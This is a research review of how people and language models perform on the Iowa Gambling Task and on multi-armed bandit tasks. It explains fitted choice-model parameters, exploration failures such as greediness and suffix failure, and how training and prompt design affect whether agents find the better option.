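Moore and colleagues combined 25 studies covering 994 brain-injured people and 1,194 healthy ones. The injured people scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen healthy person would beat a randomly chosen injured person about 66% of the time. The groups did not differ in the first twenty cards, but a gap opened in the second twenty, as healthy players began to learn.

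Smaller studies found larger differences, which can happen when small studies without a clear result stay unpublished. After a correction for this, the estimated difference fell to 0.20 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that the average effect in the wider literature is smaller than it looks. It is not a direct check on the Iowa group's patients, because it left out the group's early studies, whose participants overlapped with those of other studies. It also left out Fellows and Farah, who reported their scores in a different form.

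A low score also doesn't point to one part of the brain. Moore and colleagues could not test the effect of the damage's location because too few studies reported it. The individual studies they describe disagree. One found that only patients with ventromedial damage did worse than healthy people, others found similar problems in ventromedial and dorsolateral patients, and another found poor scores after strokes in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. In one study, 15 patients with prefrontal damage averaged 37 and the healthy group averaged 26. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that damage to the amygdala or the striatum, two structures deep in the brain, can also lower the score. The publishers of the clinical version recommend it for 13 neurological and psychiatric conditions, from schizophrenia to chronic pain. If so many conditions can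 lower the score, clinicians cannot distinguish them by the score alone.

### Failures that one low net score can hide

Each of the following problems can lower the net score. They affect the order of choices differently, and researchers have fitted mathematical models to people's choices to separate some of them. But changing the task is often a more direct way to identify which problem is lowering the score.

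- The player may explore too little. Two cards from deck D pay 50 each, deck B has been paying 100, and the player never goes back to D. The record will show one or two decks that the player hardly touched. Requiring ten cards from every deck at the start would remove the handicap, because ten cards contain each deck's full set of penalties.

- The player may forget. A large penalty drives the player away from deck B, and a few cards later the player returns, much as the Iowa patients did. A written list of all past results should help such a player. In a language agent, the equivalent problem arises when old results drop out of the context.

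- Losses may have little effect on the player. This player goes on drawing from a deck straight after a penalty and has a low lose-shift rate, even with deck A, where half the cards carry one. The version with only decks A and C gives the clearest test. The Iowa patients did not have this problem.

- The player may prefer rare losses to frequent ones, whatever they cost. Ten cards from deck A, 45 from B, 10 from C and 35 from D give a net score of −10, and only the separate deck counts show that the player has avoided the frequent penalties of deck A. Many healthy people play somewhat like this in their first 100 cards. A version with only decks B and D takes away the easy comparison and leaves the hard one.

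- The player may fail to reverse. Deck B earns an early preference, its total turns negative, and the player stays with it or keeps going back, sometimes while saying correctly that it loses money. This can look like forgetting, but a list of past results would not help. The player should do much better when the same cards come in an order that gives the bad decks no early lead.

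## How do language models perform on the Iowa Gambling Task?

Several large language models from 2024 and 2025 scored well above people on the Iowa Gambling Task, while some smaller ones did no better than random choice. The studies reporting these scores also try to explain them by fitting equations to the sequence of deck choices. Two of the studies reach opposite conclusions about whether people or language models make better use of past results, and their disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what the equations do.

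### Turning choices into parameters

A choice model is a set of equations that gives the probability that a player will choose each deck on the next round, based on the results so far and a few adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers look for the parameter values that make the player's actual choices most probable, then interpret those values as a description of how the player learns.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the prospect valence learning model with decay. The model first converts the result of each card into a subjective value $u(t)$. A net gain of $g$ is worth $g^{\alpha}$, and a net loss of $l$ is worth $-\lambda\, l^{\alpha}$.

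The parameter α is outcome sensitivity. If α is 1, a loss of 1,150 counts 11.5 times as much as a loss of 100, but if α is 0.32, it counts only about twice as much. λ is loss aversion, and a value above 1 makes a loss count more than a gain of the same size.

Next, the model updates a running value $E_j$ for every deck $j$:

$$E_j(t) = A \cdot E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t).$$

Here $\delta_j(t)$ is 1 for the deck the player just chose and 0 for the others. Every deck's old value is multiplied by $A$ on each round, so a player forgets slowly when $A$ is close to 1 and responds almost entirely to the latest card when $A$ is close to 0.

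Finally, the running values become probabilities:

$$\Pr(j) = \frac{e^{\theta E_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{\theta E_k}}, \qquad \theta = 3^{c} - 1.$$

The parameter $c$ measures choice consistency. At $c = 0$ the player picks each deck a quarter of the time, and as $c$ rises the player more often picks the deck with the highest value.

The average estimates for the people in this study were A = 0.71, α = 0.32, λ = 1.10 and c = 0.41, which makes θ about 0.57. Suppose a player with these parameters draws from deck B, then deck D, then deck B again, and the third card carries the 1,250 penalty. In the original order, the penalty comes much later. With amounts in hundreds of dollars, the first gain is worth $1^{0.32} = 1$. On the second round, that value shrinks to 0.71, while deck D receives $0.5^{0.32} = 0.80$. The third card's net loss of 1,150 is worth $-1.10 \times 11.5^{0.32} = -2.40$, so deck B's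 running value becomes $0.71 \times 0.71 - 2.40 = -1.90$.

| Round | Deck and net result | Subjective value | Running value of B | Running value of D | Chance of B next | Chance of D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, +100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | D, +50 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | B, −1,150 | −2.40 | −1.90 | 0.57 | 9% | 37% |

The loss almost drives this player away from deck B, but its effect fades quickly. If the player avoids the deck for ten rounds, the deck's running value goes from −1.90 to −0.06, about what it would be without the loss. With the average parameters for DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the study, the same three cards bring deck B's value to about −13.7, and it is still −10.9 after ten rounds of avoiding the deck.

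Forgetting accounts for only part of the difference. A player with the average human parameters would prefer the losing deck B even with a perfect memory (A = 1), because a low α makes one very large loss count for little more than two ordinary gains. Ten cards from deck B would add up to 9 × 1 − 2.40 = +6.6, and ten from deck D to about +5.8. With DeepSeek-R1's parameters, the totals are −5.6 for deck B and +1.7 for deck D. The human averages may not describe any individual, but the calculation fits the finding that healthy people often favour deck B.

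### Adding exploration to the model

These equations do not account for a player's curiosity about a deck. Ligneul (2019), in *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*, examined the choices of 504 people and found that they picked four different decks in a row in 11.1% of groups of four choices. The rate expected by chance, which he estimated by shuffling each person's choices, was 6.0%. The pattern was most common in the first 20 to 30 rounds.

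His Value plus Sequential Exploration model, or VSE, therefore gives each deck two running values and adds them together. One tracks gains and losses much as before, with a decay parameter that has the same role as $A$, although there is no loss aversion. The other depends only on how long ago the player last chose the deck. It drops to zero when the player chooses the deck, and on every later round without a choice it moves part of the way towards an exploration bonus φ:

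$$\text{Explore}_j(t+1) = \text{Explore}_j(t) + r\,\bigl(\varphi - \text{Explore}_j(t)\bigr).$$

With φ = 1 and a rate $r$ of 0.5, a deck's bonus reaches 0.5 after one round of neglect, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Players with a positive bonus tend to return to neglected decks, while those with a negative bonus prefer familiar ones. VSE reproduced 59% of the 504 people's choices, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

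### How much 100 choices can reveal

Researchers can check such estimates by simulating players with known parameters, fitting the model to the simulated choices and comparing the estimates with the true values. *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for a language model combined with a different choice model of the Iowa Gambling Task, using data with 100 rounds per person. For the core parameters, the correlations between true and estimated values were above 0.67. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* rates correlations between 0.6 and 0.75 as good and higher ones as excellent. At a correlation of 0.67, however, the true values explain less than half of the variation in the estimates.

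More choices would make parameter estimates more reliable. In a different learning task, *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* reports a correlation of 0.61 for one parameter after 200 choices, 0.82 after 1,000 and 0.97 after 5,000. A hundred choices are probably enough to compare large groups, but they provide little information about a single player. In Ligneul's simulations, the fitting procedure usually identified the correct model when VSE or the prospect valence model with decay had generated the choices, but it was much less accurate for some competing models.

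A good correlation also depends on the fitted model being roughly right. If a player does something the equations leave out, such as sampling the decks in turn, the fitting procedure can only account for that behavior by adjusting the existing parameters.

### Five language models and 120 people

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. To reduce the chance that the models would recognise the task, they replaced the decks with four treasure chests and changed the payoffs. They kept the basic structure, in which two chests paid more per choice but lost points overall. The game lasted 80 rounds, and the researchers varied the order of the chests so that a preference for one position would not decide the outcome.

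People and models received the same instructions, which said that some chests were worse than others, that the computer did not impose losses at random, and that a player could still win by avoiding the worst chests. But each prompt to a language model also listed every earlier choice with its reward and penalty, along with the total so far. People saw the score for the round and their total, so they apparently had to remember which chest had produced which result.

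Every language model outscored the people by a wide margin. The table's deck columns give the percentage of choices from each deck in the last ten rounds. The final column, derived from the study's rank tests, gives the chance that a run of the model would have a higher net score than a randomly chosen person.

| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Bad decks | Chance of outscoring a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
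| People | 32.3 | 29.4 | 38.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 44.3 | 28.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.9 | 56.6 | 3.5 | 92% |
| o4-mini | 80.3 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 87.9 | 2.8 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9 | 39.3 | 2.8 | 95% |

Four of the five models had almost stopped drawing from the bad decks by the end. Their scores came close to those of two standard bandit strategies, one of which usually takes the best option so far and occasionally tries another at random. The fifth, GPT-4o, also did better than people, but it still drew more than a quarter of its last cards from the bad decks.

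Li and colleagues conclude from choices between decks C and D that language models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur. The evidence is weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o preferred deck D, where penalties are rare, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred deck C, where penalties are frequent and small. The two decks are worth the same, so a player loses nothing by settling on whichever one it finds first.

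Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 88% of its last cards from deck D and fewer than 3% from A and B together. Since B and D have penalties equally often, it must have responded to the size of the rare losses. The heavy preference of o4-mini for deck C is more ambiguous. *Strategy switching in a sequence of decisions* (Hu, Shen and Dai, 2023) lists the standard payoffs, in which no card from deck C leaves the player more than 25 worse off. A player who leaves a deck only after a net loss of more than 25 on one card will therefore also end up on deck C and stay there.

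The fitted parameters also differed between people and models. These are the averages, with an extra column for $A^{10}$, the share of a result's influence that remains after ten rounds.

| Player | A | Left after ten rounds | α | λ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 3% | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 21% | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 37% | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
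| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 55% | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 80% | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 88% | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |

The largest difference is in α, where every model's value is more than two and a half times the human average. Large losses seem to have influenced the models' choices much more than people's.

Li and colleagues call $A$ the learning rate, which can mislead readers because in many learning models a higher learning rate means that new results replace old ones faster. Here, a higher $A$ means that old results keep their influence longer. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, which describes the software used in their analysis, lists $A$ as the decay rate in this model and uses "learning rate" for a related one. Li and colleagues correctly say that a high $A$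 means more reliance on accumulated outcomes. But they also say that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did, when the equation implies that people weighted them less evenly. For a player with $A$ = 0.71, a result from ten rounds ago counts for 3% as much as a new one.

The other parameters also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues report higher choice consistency in all five models than in people, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's average was the same as the human average. People's loss aversion varied so much that its average was 1.10 but its median was 0.59. $c$ cannot be interpreted on its own, because the choice probabilities depend on θ multiplied by the running values. Gemini's running values would differ far more from deck to deck than a typical person's, so it would choose more predictably even with the same $c$.

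The estimates also vary little between runs of the same model. The standard deviation of $A$ is 0.0012 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.126 for people. Part of the reason may be that the researchers estimated all the runs of a model together, which pulls individual estimates towards the group average when the runs are similar. The resulting standardised differences are very large, such as more than seven standard deviations for α in GPT-4o, but they do not measure how certain the parameters are.

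To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers ran 19 variants of the task on GPT-4o, ten times each. For example, they changed the scale of the payoffs and turned the chests into investments or medical treatments. GPT-4o preferred deck D to deck C in all 19 variants. The researchers did not try the variants on the other four models, so the results do not show whether those models would still play near-perfectly after such changes.

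Newer models have superseded all five, and fitted parameters can change a lot from one version to the next. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models a series of gambles with stated odds. GPT-3.5 was highly loss averse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss averse as people, and GPT-4.1 was not loss averse. Choices also became more consistent with each version. The task involves no learning about hidden payoffs, but the results are a good reason not to apply a 2024 model's parameters to its successors.

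### Random labels and 1,763 students

*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with 1,763 Chinese undergraduates on a clinical version of the task, in which the gains and losses change as the game goes on. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and two from the Chinese company Zhipu, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. Each model played 48 times with ordinary instructions and 48 times with a request to reason step by step. The decks had random three-letter names instead of A, B, C and D, and the researchers rotated which name belonged to which deck.

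With ordinary instructions, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview kept making the same choices without adapting to the results. The researchers treated this as a failure to follow the instructions and excluded those conditions from further analysis.

Excluding models that didn't respond to feedback makes sense in a study of how players learn, because equations about learning are of little use for describing a player who ignores the results. But it removes some of the most important cases for a study of hidden losses. A language agent that repeats a losing choice in a real business loses money even if a psychology study would exclude its data. The remaining results describe only models that had already shown they could respond to feedback, whereas the human group included both good and bad players.

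DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview finished with significantly more money on average than the students. Zhang and colleagues then compared the models with the 48 students who had won the most, fewer than 3% of the whole group, and found no significant difference. This comparison is demanding because some of those students probably won partly through luck. But with only 48 players in each group, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models and these students played equally well.

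VSE explained the choices of both people and language models better than four other choice models. The language models had higher value sensitivity than the students overall and about the same as the best 48 students, and they chose more consistently than both groups. But both groups of students retained more of the influence of past results than the language models did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that emotional systems such as somatic markers may give people this advantage, but this is speculation because they did not measure emotion.

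### Who makes better use of past results?

Li and colleagues found that language models rely more than people do on accumulated outcomes, but Zhang and colleagues found that people are better at integrating past outcomes. The names of the parameters do not explain this conflict, because both $A$ in the first study and the decay parameter in VSE multiply a deck's old value on every round, and for both a value of 1 means that the player forgets nothing.

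The choice of equations could explain much of it. Suppose a person wins three times on deck C and then tries D, A and B in turn. VSE can account for these switches with an exploration bonus. The prospect valence model has no such bonus, so it can account for them only by treating the person's choices as noisy or by letting deck C's value fade quickly. Faster fading lowers the parameter $A$, which makes exploration look like forgetting.

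A player who stays with one deck can produce the opposite error. In the prospect valence model, if the player chooses the same deck every time and it always pays the same amount, the deck's running value builds up to $u/(1-A)$, where $u$ is the value of one gain. That is about 3.4 times $u$ when $A$ = 0.71 and 50 times $u$ when $A$ = 0.98. A high $A$ therefore makes long runs on a single deck very likely, so the fitting procedure may give a high $A$ to a language model that simply repeats its previous choice. Worthy, Pang and Byrne warned in 2013 that, in choice models with decay, a habit of repeating choices can be confused with a preference for the most valuable option. In VSE, a negative exploration bonus can account for some of this repetition, which could lower the estimate of memory.

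Li and colleagues used fixed payoffs, so an old result was as informative as a new one. In the clinical version, the amounts change, so old results become less relevant and a good player has reason to give them less weight. This could also explain why the estimates for language models were lower in the second study, but it doesn't explain why the estimates for people were higher than those for the models, since people faced the same changing payoffs.

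Differences between the groups of people are a less likely explanation. Both studies tested students in China, and Zhang and colleagues got the same result whether they included all their players or only the best ones. Differences between the language models are harder to rule out, because no model appears in both studies. All five models in the first study had a higher $A$ than the human average, so one unusual model is unlikely to have produced that result. But those models' prompts also listed every earlier result, so their high $A$ may reflect that record more than a general ability to learn.

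The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the two choice models divide memory, habit and exploration differently, and that differences in the payoffs and language models also contribute. Li and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could fit VSE to the same choices. If the memory estimate were then higher for people than for the language models, the conflict would come mainly from the choice models. Until this is tested, neither study supports a general claim about whether people or language models make better use of past outcomes. Both studies found that language models respond more strongly to the size of outcomes than most people do, and usually choose more consistently.

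### Small models and written reflections

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested smaller models that anyone can download. They used the treasure-chest wording from Li and colleagues with the original rewards of 100 and 50. Their main interest was emotion, but they also compared three ways of turning a language model into an agent:

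- The history-only agent received a list of all past rounds before each choice.
- The reasoning agent wrote a short chain of reasoning before each choice, and this text stayed in its growing context. The design is known as ReAct.
- The reflective agent kept a short written memory, which it revised after looking at the last three rounds. It then chose a deck with the help of that memory. The design is known as Reflexion.

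Each combination of model and agent played 18 times, with different random seeds and deck orders. The table gives the average net score without induced emotion, first for rounds 1–20 and then for rounds 21–40. The highest possible score in each block is 20.

| Language model | History only | Reasoning | Written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | +1.4, then +7.8 | −2.2, then +4.1 | −4.6, then +12.2 |
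| Qwen3-4B | −2.1, then −2.9 | +1.2, then +3.6 | −2.1, then +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.4, then −2.7 | 0.0, then 0.0 | 0.0, then +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.3, then −2.7 | −2.1, then −0.6 | +1.4, then +3.6 |

The reflective agent improved fastest. Averaged over the four small models, its score rose from −1.3 to +6.2, while the reasoning agent's rose from −0.8 to +1.8. The history-only agent improved only with GPT-oss-20b and did slightly worse in the second block with each of the other models, even though every past result was in its prompt. Over the full 40 rounds, however, GPT-oss-20b scored slightly higher with the history alone than with reflections, because the reflective agent started so badly.

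Reflection itself may not have produced the improvement. When updating its memory, the agent had to account for its mistakes, and its instructions included an example in which an agent that had tried A and B but forgotten C should plan to achieve C. Because the decks in the task were also called A, B, C and D, this example was close to a hint to try the neglected ones. A fairer comparison would give the other two agents the same hint.

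Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning also had an odd result. Its average score was exactly zero in both blocks, with no variation between runs, and it ended with neither a profit nor a loss. An agent that took the four decks in strict rotation would produce this result, because ten cards from each deck give a combined total of zero. Such an agent would have sampled every deck without learning which to prefer. Its net score would equal the expected score of random choice, so only the order of its choices could be used to tell the two apart.

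Some agents also made money while choosing badly. Given only the history, Llama-3.1-8B had a net score of −4 over 40 rounds. The expected result for that score is a loss of about $100, but the model made an average profit of $125. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar score and made about $70. In 40 rounds, an agent can collect gains from deck B without paying its full share of penalties, so an evaluator who looked only at the balance would have missed the bad choices. Ho and colleagues found that the agents tended to choose the decks with rare losses, including the bad one.

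To induce anger, the researchers asked each model to imagine and describe an infuriating scene without naming the emotion. They then put the description into the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. They compared scores and profits with and without anger for all 12 combinations of model and agent. Two of the 48 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

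This does not rule out a moderate effect. For the reflective agents, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least about six to eight points in a block, equivalent to moving three or four of twenty choices from bad decks to good ones or the reverse. The researchers did find some differences on narrower questions. For example, after a poor first block, the angry version of GPT-oss-20b was less likely to recover than the neutral one. But they looked for such patterns after finding no general effect, and this one was significant in only one of the four models, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) takes a more direct approach, altering the internal signals of a very small model in a simplified version of the task.

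### How much a high net score proves

A high net score is good evidence that a language model can respond to rare losses when it has a clear and complete record of them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the prompt supplied the running total and listed each penalty next to the chest that had produced it. This made it easy for the models to detect that they were losing and to trace each loss to their own choice. They still had to compare the chests and choose accordingly, and four of the five models did this very well.

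A model could score very well on the usual task without being able to tell a deck that loses money overall from one that merely has an occasional bad card. With DeepSeek-R1's fitted parameters, one early loss of 1,250 makes another choice of deck B extremely unlikely for many rounds. Such a strong reaction is never a mistake in this task, because deck B loses money overall and a player who abandons deck D can earn just as much from deck C. If deck B's penalty were only 500, it would be the best deck, and abandoning it would cost the player 25 per card.

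As with people, a high score does not show how well a model handles delayed or unrecorded losses. The scores also do not show how a model would do if early results dropped out of its context, as they can in a long business task. Li and colleagues required the models to write down a reason before each choice but did not analyse the reasons, so their results cannot show whether a model that correctly describes the danger of a deck is more likely to avoid it.

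Random labels and reworded instructions make it harder for a model to rely on what it learned about the task in training, but they don't rule this out. There appear to be no published results on this task for models released since mid-2026. Several models did well in 2025, so these newer ones would probably get high net scores, and a test with the usual payoffs would be unlikely to reveal much about them.

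## Do language models explore enough to find the better option?

An agent can read every result correctly and still lose money for as long as the game lasts. The hot-stove effect alone can cause this if one bad early result keeps the agent away from the better option for good. The Iowa Gambling Task has two equally good decks, so an agent that gives up on one can do just as well with the other, but in a game with only one good option, it would be left with worse ones.

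### How a greedy rule gets stuck

Suppose an agent begins with one draw from each option. The 100 option pays 100, but the 50 option carries its 250 penalty on the first card, for a net of −200. A greedy rule always chooses the option with the best average so far, so it goes back to the 100 option. On the ninth card from that option, the 1,250 penalty pulls the average down to −39. After ten cards the average is −25, which is the option's true value per card. This is still higher than −200, so the greedy rule never returns to the 50 option. After 100 choices it has lost 2,800, and its regret is 4,950.

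The rule has made no mistake in its arithmetic. Its estimate for the 50 option is wrong because it rests on a single card, and a greedy rule takes no account of how many cards lie behind an average. An upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, does. It scores each option by adding a bonus to the average, and the bonus is larger for options it has tried less often. In the version that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use in *When Greedy Wins*, the score of option $a$ is

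$$\text{score}_a = \bar{x}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the option's average result so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has chosen it, $t$ is the total number of choices so far, and $C$ sets how much the rule explores. With $C$ = 200, the two options look like this after ten choices:

| Option | Cards drawn | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 option | 9 | −39 | 101 | 62 |
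| 50 option | 1 | −200 | 303 | 103 |

UCB therefore tries the 50 option again on its eleventh choice. If that option's penalty falls on the first of every ten cards, the next nine cards pay 50 each and its average rises to +25. The bonus for the 100 option grows slowly while it goes unchosen. UCB returns to the 100 option on choice 41, draws the next 1,250 penalty on choice 50, and takes the 50 option for the rest of the game. It finishes 1,200 ahead, with a regret of 950.

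A greedy rule often does well. If the first card from the 50 option had paid 50, the rule would have left the 100 option after its ninth card and found the better option. Some of its runs therefore go well and others go very badly, and an average over many runs can hide the bad ones.

### Suffix failure in earlier models

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, looked for this kind of split in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main test, a model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The researchers varied the story, the answer format, how the prompt presented past results, whether it hinted at the need to explore, and whether the model could reason in writing before answering.

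A run counted as a suffix failure when the model never chose the best button after a given round, usually the halfway point. Playing longer does not fix this, because a model that never presses the best button gets no new information about it.

The table compares GPT-4 with three fixed rules. Thompson sampling, another standard bandit strategy, randomly draws a plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. On the reward scale, 0 is the expected result of always pressing a worse button, and 1 is the expected result of always pressing the best one.

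| Chooser | Runs with a suffix failure | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.40 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, the prompt that worked | 0% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had the highest median reward in the table, even though in half of its runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. The researchers could afford only ten runs of each GPT-4 prompt, and luck has a large effect on earnings over 100 rounds. When they ran the basic prompt for 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4 earned much less than UCB.

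Of the ten GPT-4 configurations in the main test, seven had suffix failures in 20% to 70% of runs. Two others avoided them by pressing all the buttons about equally often throughout, so they gathered information without using it. Only one configuration explored and then settled on the best button. Its prompt hinted at the need to explore, replaced the list of past results with a tally for each button, and reminded the model to reason step by step.

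Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute much of this success to the tally. In a longer check with 40 runs of 200 rounds, suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the tally and 12% with the raw list. That is a difference of about one run versus five, which is weak evidence for the effect of the tally on its own. The models are also more than three years old, so their scores are more dated than the method of counting suffix failures.

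### Greediness, frequency bias and the effect of training

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined why models stop exploring. They tested Google's open model Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and measured coverage, the share of options that a model tried at least once. With ten options, 50 choices and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, every model tried about 25%. With 20 options, even the largest models covered 45%.

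The models stopped trying new options after about ten choices. By then they had found one with a fairly high reward among the few they had tried, and they kept choosing it. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness. It is a more basic failure than the one in the card example, where the greedy rule had at least tried both options.

A model can also repeat an option simply because the option's name appears often in its prompt. To test for this frequency bias, the researchers wrote artificial histories that repeated one option regardless of its payoff. The smallest model chose the most frequent option 96% of the time. The largest did so only 14% of the time, though it was still greedy. An agent with frequency bias that has drawn eight times from the 100 option will tend to draw from it again, even if all eight cards lost money.

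The models were much better at using evidence than at collecting it. When the researchers made the agent try every option once at the start, the largest model came close to UCB. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested the two abilities separately and found reasoning models the most promising at picking the best option from existing data. They also found language models useful for suggesting what to try when there are many options with meaningful names. This is an advantage over UCB, which has to treat every untried option alike.

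Training can increase exploration. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the smaller models on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for what their choices earned. Regret fell, and the smallest model's coverage rose by about 12 percentage points after an early dip. Frequency bias also weakened: when the artificial history contained at most ten repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent option 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that option often after many repetitions. An extra reward for trying each new option raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%.

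Training that rewards only success may reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored three environments without an assigned task. The original Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of what there was to find, compared with 18.8% for a version trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

Chen and colleagues show that a model can have lower regret without exploring better. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit tasks, either by having them imitate UCB or by reinforcement learning. The trained models matched UCB and Thompson sampling on average regret, even on tasks six times longer than those in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best option early and never return to it. Some models that learned from UCB outperformed it on average by dropping an option after a few poor results, when UCB would have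 kept trying it.

Both findings can hold at once because regret is an average. For example, a careful agent might have a regret of 400 from testing in every game. A bolder agent might have a regret of only 100 in 95 games out of 100, but get stuck in the other five, like the greedy rule in the card example, and have a regret of 4,950 in each. The bolder agent looks better because its average regret is lower, at about 343. But a company that runs one agent for a year gets only one game, so it would probably prefer the careful agent.

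### Do newer models still stop too early?

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a more practical version of the problem. An agent had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had used each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored.

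Over thirty runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, so in most runs they used the better peer either nearly always or hardly ever. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others in several versions of the task, but it often got stuck too. UCB kept testing both peers and gradually favoured the better one.

An agent can reason well here and still end up with the worse peer, because the two are hard to tell apart. Even if an agent used each peer 25 times, the worse one would be tied or ahead in about 28% of runs. Ending up with the worse peer also means only about five fewer correct answers over the whole game. It is more worrying that agents settled on a peer after a few answers, when the tally was almost no evidence of which was better, and then did not check their choice.

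A follow-up test with Qwen2.5-7B widened the gap to 60% against 40%. The model still finished with the worse peer in half of the runs, no better than picking one at random at the start. That share fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores. So this model could follow an exploration rule but could not reliably calculate the scores itself. Choi and colleagues did not report this test for GPT-5.

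Other recent results are more favourable. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 45 people on a ten-round game with two options. It separated random exploration, in which choices are noisy, from directed exploration, in which players pick an option because they know little about it. With built-in reasoning switched on, the models did about as much of both as people did. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same regret as UCB in a game with three options and random labels such as "f4tjo5".

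A greedy rule that begins with one draw from each option would do well in both of these games. In the results that Austin and colleagues report for Gemini, each option paid the same amount every time, so a player who tried all three once knew every payoff. In the game that Zhang and colleagues used, the options usually differed by much more than the random variation in their payoffs. Hidden losses require an agent to go back to an option whose first results were misleading, and the experiment with two peers tests that more directly.

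A very brief answer format can also make a model look more rigid than it is. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two planets by answering with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. When both planets gave rewards equally often, the models stuck mostly to one planet in at least 90% of runs under the least random setting, but this loses no reward when the planets are equally good. When one planet gave rewards 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models almost always chose the better one. However, the better one was always Planet X, which the models almost always tried first, so the experiment does not show whether they would have found it under the other label.

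Labels can stop a model from exploring even when the feedback is perfectly clear. Austin and colleagues swapped the names of the best and worst options, so that the best was called, for example, "Lowest". On a scale from 0 (perfect play) to 1 (the worst possible), Qwen3-32B's regret rose from about 0.16 with random labels to between 0.71 and 0.90 with swapped ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much harder to mislead, but its regret rose from 0.15 to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes with misleading names. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, real options nearly always have suggestive names, and a buyer's "premium supplier" may be the one that loses money.

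The same experiment found that models explored more when rewards were negative than when they were positive. The effect was strong in the open models Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 and limited in Gemini. This is a problem when losses are hidden, because the 100 option gives a positive result nine times in ten. An agent that needs a negative reward before it explores will usually not try other options until it has taken the loss.

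Models also struggle when there are too many options to try them all. Simple rules for exploring beat the language models on every task in *Failing to Explore* (2026). In a search for the highest point on a curve, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B often found a minor peak and spent most of its remaining attempts near it.

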